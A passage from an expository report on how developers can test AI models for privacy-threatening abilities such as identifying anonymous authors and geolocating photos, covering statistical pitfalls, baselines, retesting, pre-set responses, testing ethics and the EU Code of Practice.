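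Developers already make this kind of effort for other dangers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares their methods. Its examples include flexible limits on how much a model may write in cyber tests, and counting a weapons-related task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

### Averages that hide the people at risk

An average can make an ability look weak when it is very strong for some people. Suppose 5% of writers are well known to a model, which names them 92% of the time, and it names the other writers 2% of the time. The average is

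0.05 × 92% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.5%.

The model will almost certainly identify a well-known writer who publishes something anonymously. Well-known writers are 5% of the writers but account for 71% of the correct answers. A developer that sees only the overall accuracy of 6.5% might decide that the model is bad at identifying authors.

The pattern appears in real data. Given ordinary peer reviews contributed by six researchers, Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 66% of the reviews by the two most senior researchers and 23% of the reviews by the other four.

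A random sample may include too few members of a small group to measure it precisely. Among 200 randomly chosen writers, only about ten would be well known to the model, and the standard error of their 92% would be about 9 percentage points. If the tester instead uses the model's familiarity ratings to pick 100 writers from each group, that standard error falls to about 3 points. The tester can still calculate the overall average by weighting the groups by their true shares, 5% and 95%.

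For photos, the useful groups include homes, landmarks, indoor scenes and different countries. For personal traits, they include people who don't fit the stereotype. Results should count people as well as items, since someone who posts often gives a model many chances to identify them. Desai and colleagues tested fewer than two comments per Reddit user on average, but Fable 5.2 still named 26% of the 860 users at least once.

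### When a test finds nothing

Thirty failures in a row do not show that an ability is absent. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This approximation is called the rule of three. After 30 trials with no success, the true success rate could still be about 10%. It takes about 300 trials with no success to lower that limit to 1%, and at that rate a model could still find the locations of 10,000 photos out of a million.

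The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases of interest. Thirty texts by three writers are closer to three trials than to thirty, because a model tends to recognise a writer repeatedly or not at all. In the example with the 6.5% average, a model tested on 30 texts by randomly chosen writers would name none of them correctly about 13% of the time, although it can name nearly every writer it knows well.

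### Choosing what to compare with

Testers should give the same items to the model, a professional, an ordinary person and an existing tool, and record what each answer costs. In an invented example with 100 photos, an investigator locates 60 at $100 per attempt, an ordinary person locates 5, a reverse image search locates 15, and the model locates 25 at 20 cents per attempt. The investigator is much more accurate, but each correct location costs $167, compared with 80 cents for the model.

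It also matters whether the model and the search tool succeed on the same photos. If reverse image search could already find 12 of the model's 25 correct locations, releasing the model exposes 13 more. The developer would overstate the effect of the release by reporting only the 25, and understate it by reporting only the 10-point difference in accuracy.

None of this measures how much a model helps the person using it. The Active Site trial measured that by randomly assigning people to work with or without language models. A developer could do the same with volunteers and unpublished photos, which would also show how often people accept a confident wrong answer.

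### Repeating the tests

A new model can quickly make old test results obsolete. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and was far better at naming writers. New tools can also make results obsolete without any change to the model, so a developer should rerun a small fixed set of tests whenever it adds search, image zoom or access to a user's files.

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice sets out a similar arrangement for severe risks. Companies that sign the Code agree to run lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life. These points can depend on training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, or what the model can use.

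### What a result should lead to

A developer should decide how to respond to each possible result before seeing the scores, because a company about to launch a product has a motive to explain away bad news. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters in advance how different results would change their view of the danger. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's similar annual estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the condition that models had several specified abilities. Experts on stalking and harassment could answer similar questions about a model that finds a quarter of residential streets.

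The developer can then match its response to the danger. If the model adds nothing to existing tools, the developer can publish the score and release the model. If the model reveals private people's homes or names much more often than those tools, the developer could limit bulk requests, watch for accounts that repeatedly ask about one person, and train the model to refuse to name private individuals. Banning all location questions would be excessive, since it would also stop people from sorting old holiday photos. If the model can identify large numbers of people cheaply, the developer should delay the release or restrict access until tests show that the safeguards work.

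The limits should apply to the group most at risk rather than to the average. They should also be stricter for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that other people already have.

### Testing on real people

Tests with real people are more realistic than tests with invented ones, but they can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. It is safest to test with adults who volunteer their own unpublished material, know which facts the testers will look for and can withdraw. Testers should agree beforehand what to do if the model deduces something unexpected, such as a second account or an illness. They could tell only the participant and then delete the result.

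Volunteers are unlikely to represent everyone, especially people who are hiding from someone. Invented profiles can fill some of the gaps, though their hidden details may be easier to deduce than those in real profiles. Testing on people who never volunteered needs a stronger justification and independent review. For the ICML study, Desai and colleagues got ethics approval and used services whose terms ruled out training on the texts. For DeepSeek's model, they chose hosts that kept no data. They have not released any of the models' guesses about who wrote the texts.

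Publishing the results creates another risk, because people learn that the skill exists and how to use it. Desai and colleagues accept that some readers may try to unmask someone, but argue that anyone can already paste a text into a chatbot and that delay would only keep writers from learning about the danger. They informed Anthropic and OpenAI before publication, which gave the companies a chance to respond.

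This argument is convincing for an ability that the public can already use. It is weaker for an unreleased model, because a detailed method would give attackers a head start and a public benchmark would give other developers a score to improve. The developer could publish the scores for each group at release but keep the test items and the most effective prompts private. However, outside testers need some protection against having their findings kept secret indefinitely. Under the Code's rules for monitoring released models, a company can normally delay publication of independent evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

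### What the rules require

The EU's rules do not explicitly require developers to test for geolocation, attribute inference or author identification. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary and offers companies one way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

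Every company that signs the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises this list for almost leaving out fundamental rights. Privacy is among the examples elsewhere in the Code that companies must consider when they look for further risks. A company has to act on such a risk only if it concludes that it is systemic. Among other things, a systemic risk must come from the most advanced abilities and be able to spread widely.

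A model that can cheaply identify thousands of anonymous people could plausibly meet that definition. If a company agreed, it would have to search for unexpected behaviour, using methods at least as good as those of likely attackers. Its testers would also need access to a version of the model with few safeguards, and enough time to test it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Trait inference might also come under harmful manipulation, because that category includes personalised targeting. But a company could test how persuasive its model is without checking whether the model's guesses about people are right.

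Some framework documents cover more than the four risks. One hosted by METR (2025) and keyed to the Code includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and properties. Another, on METR's older website, has sections on exploratory testing, forecasting and reassessment after important changes. These documents include several steps of the programme, but a developer could follow them all without testing whether its model can work out where a photo was taken.
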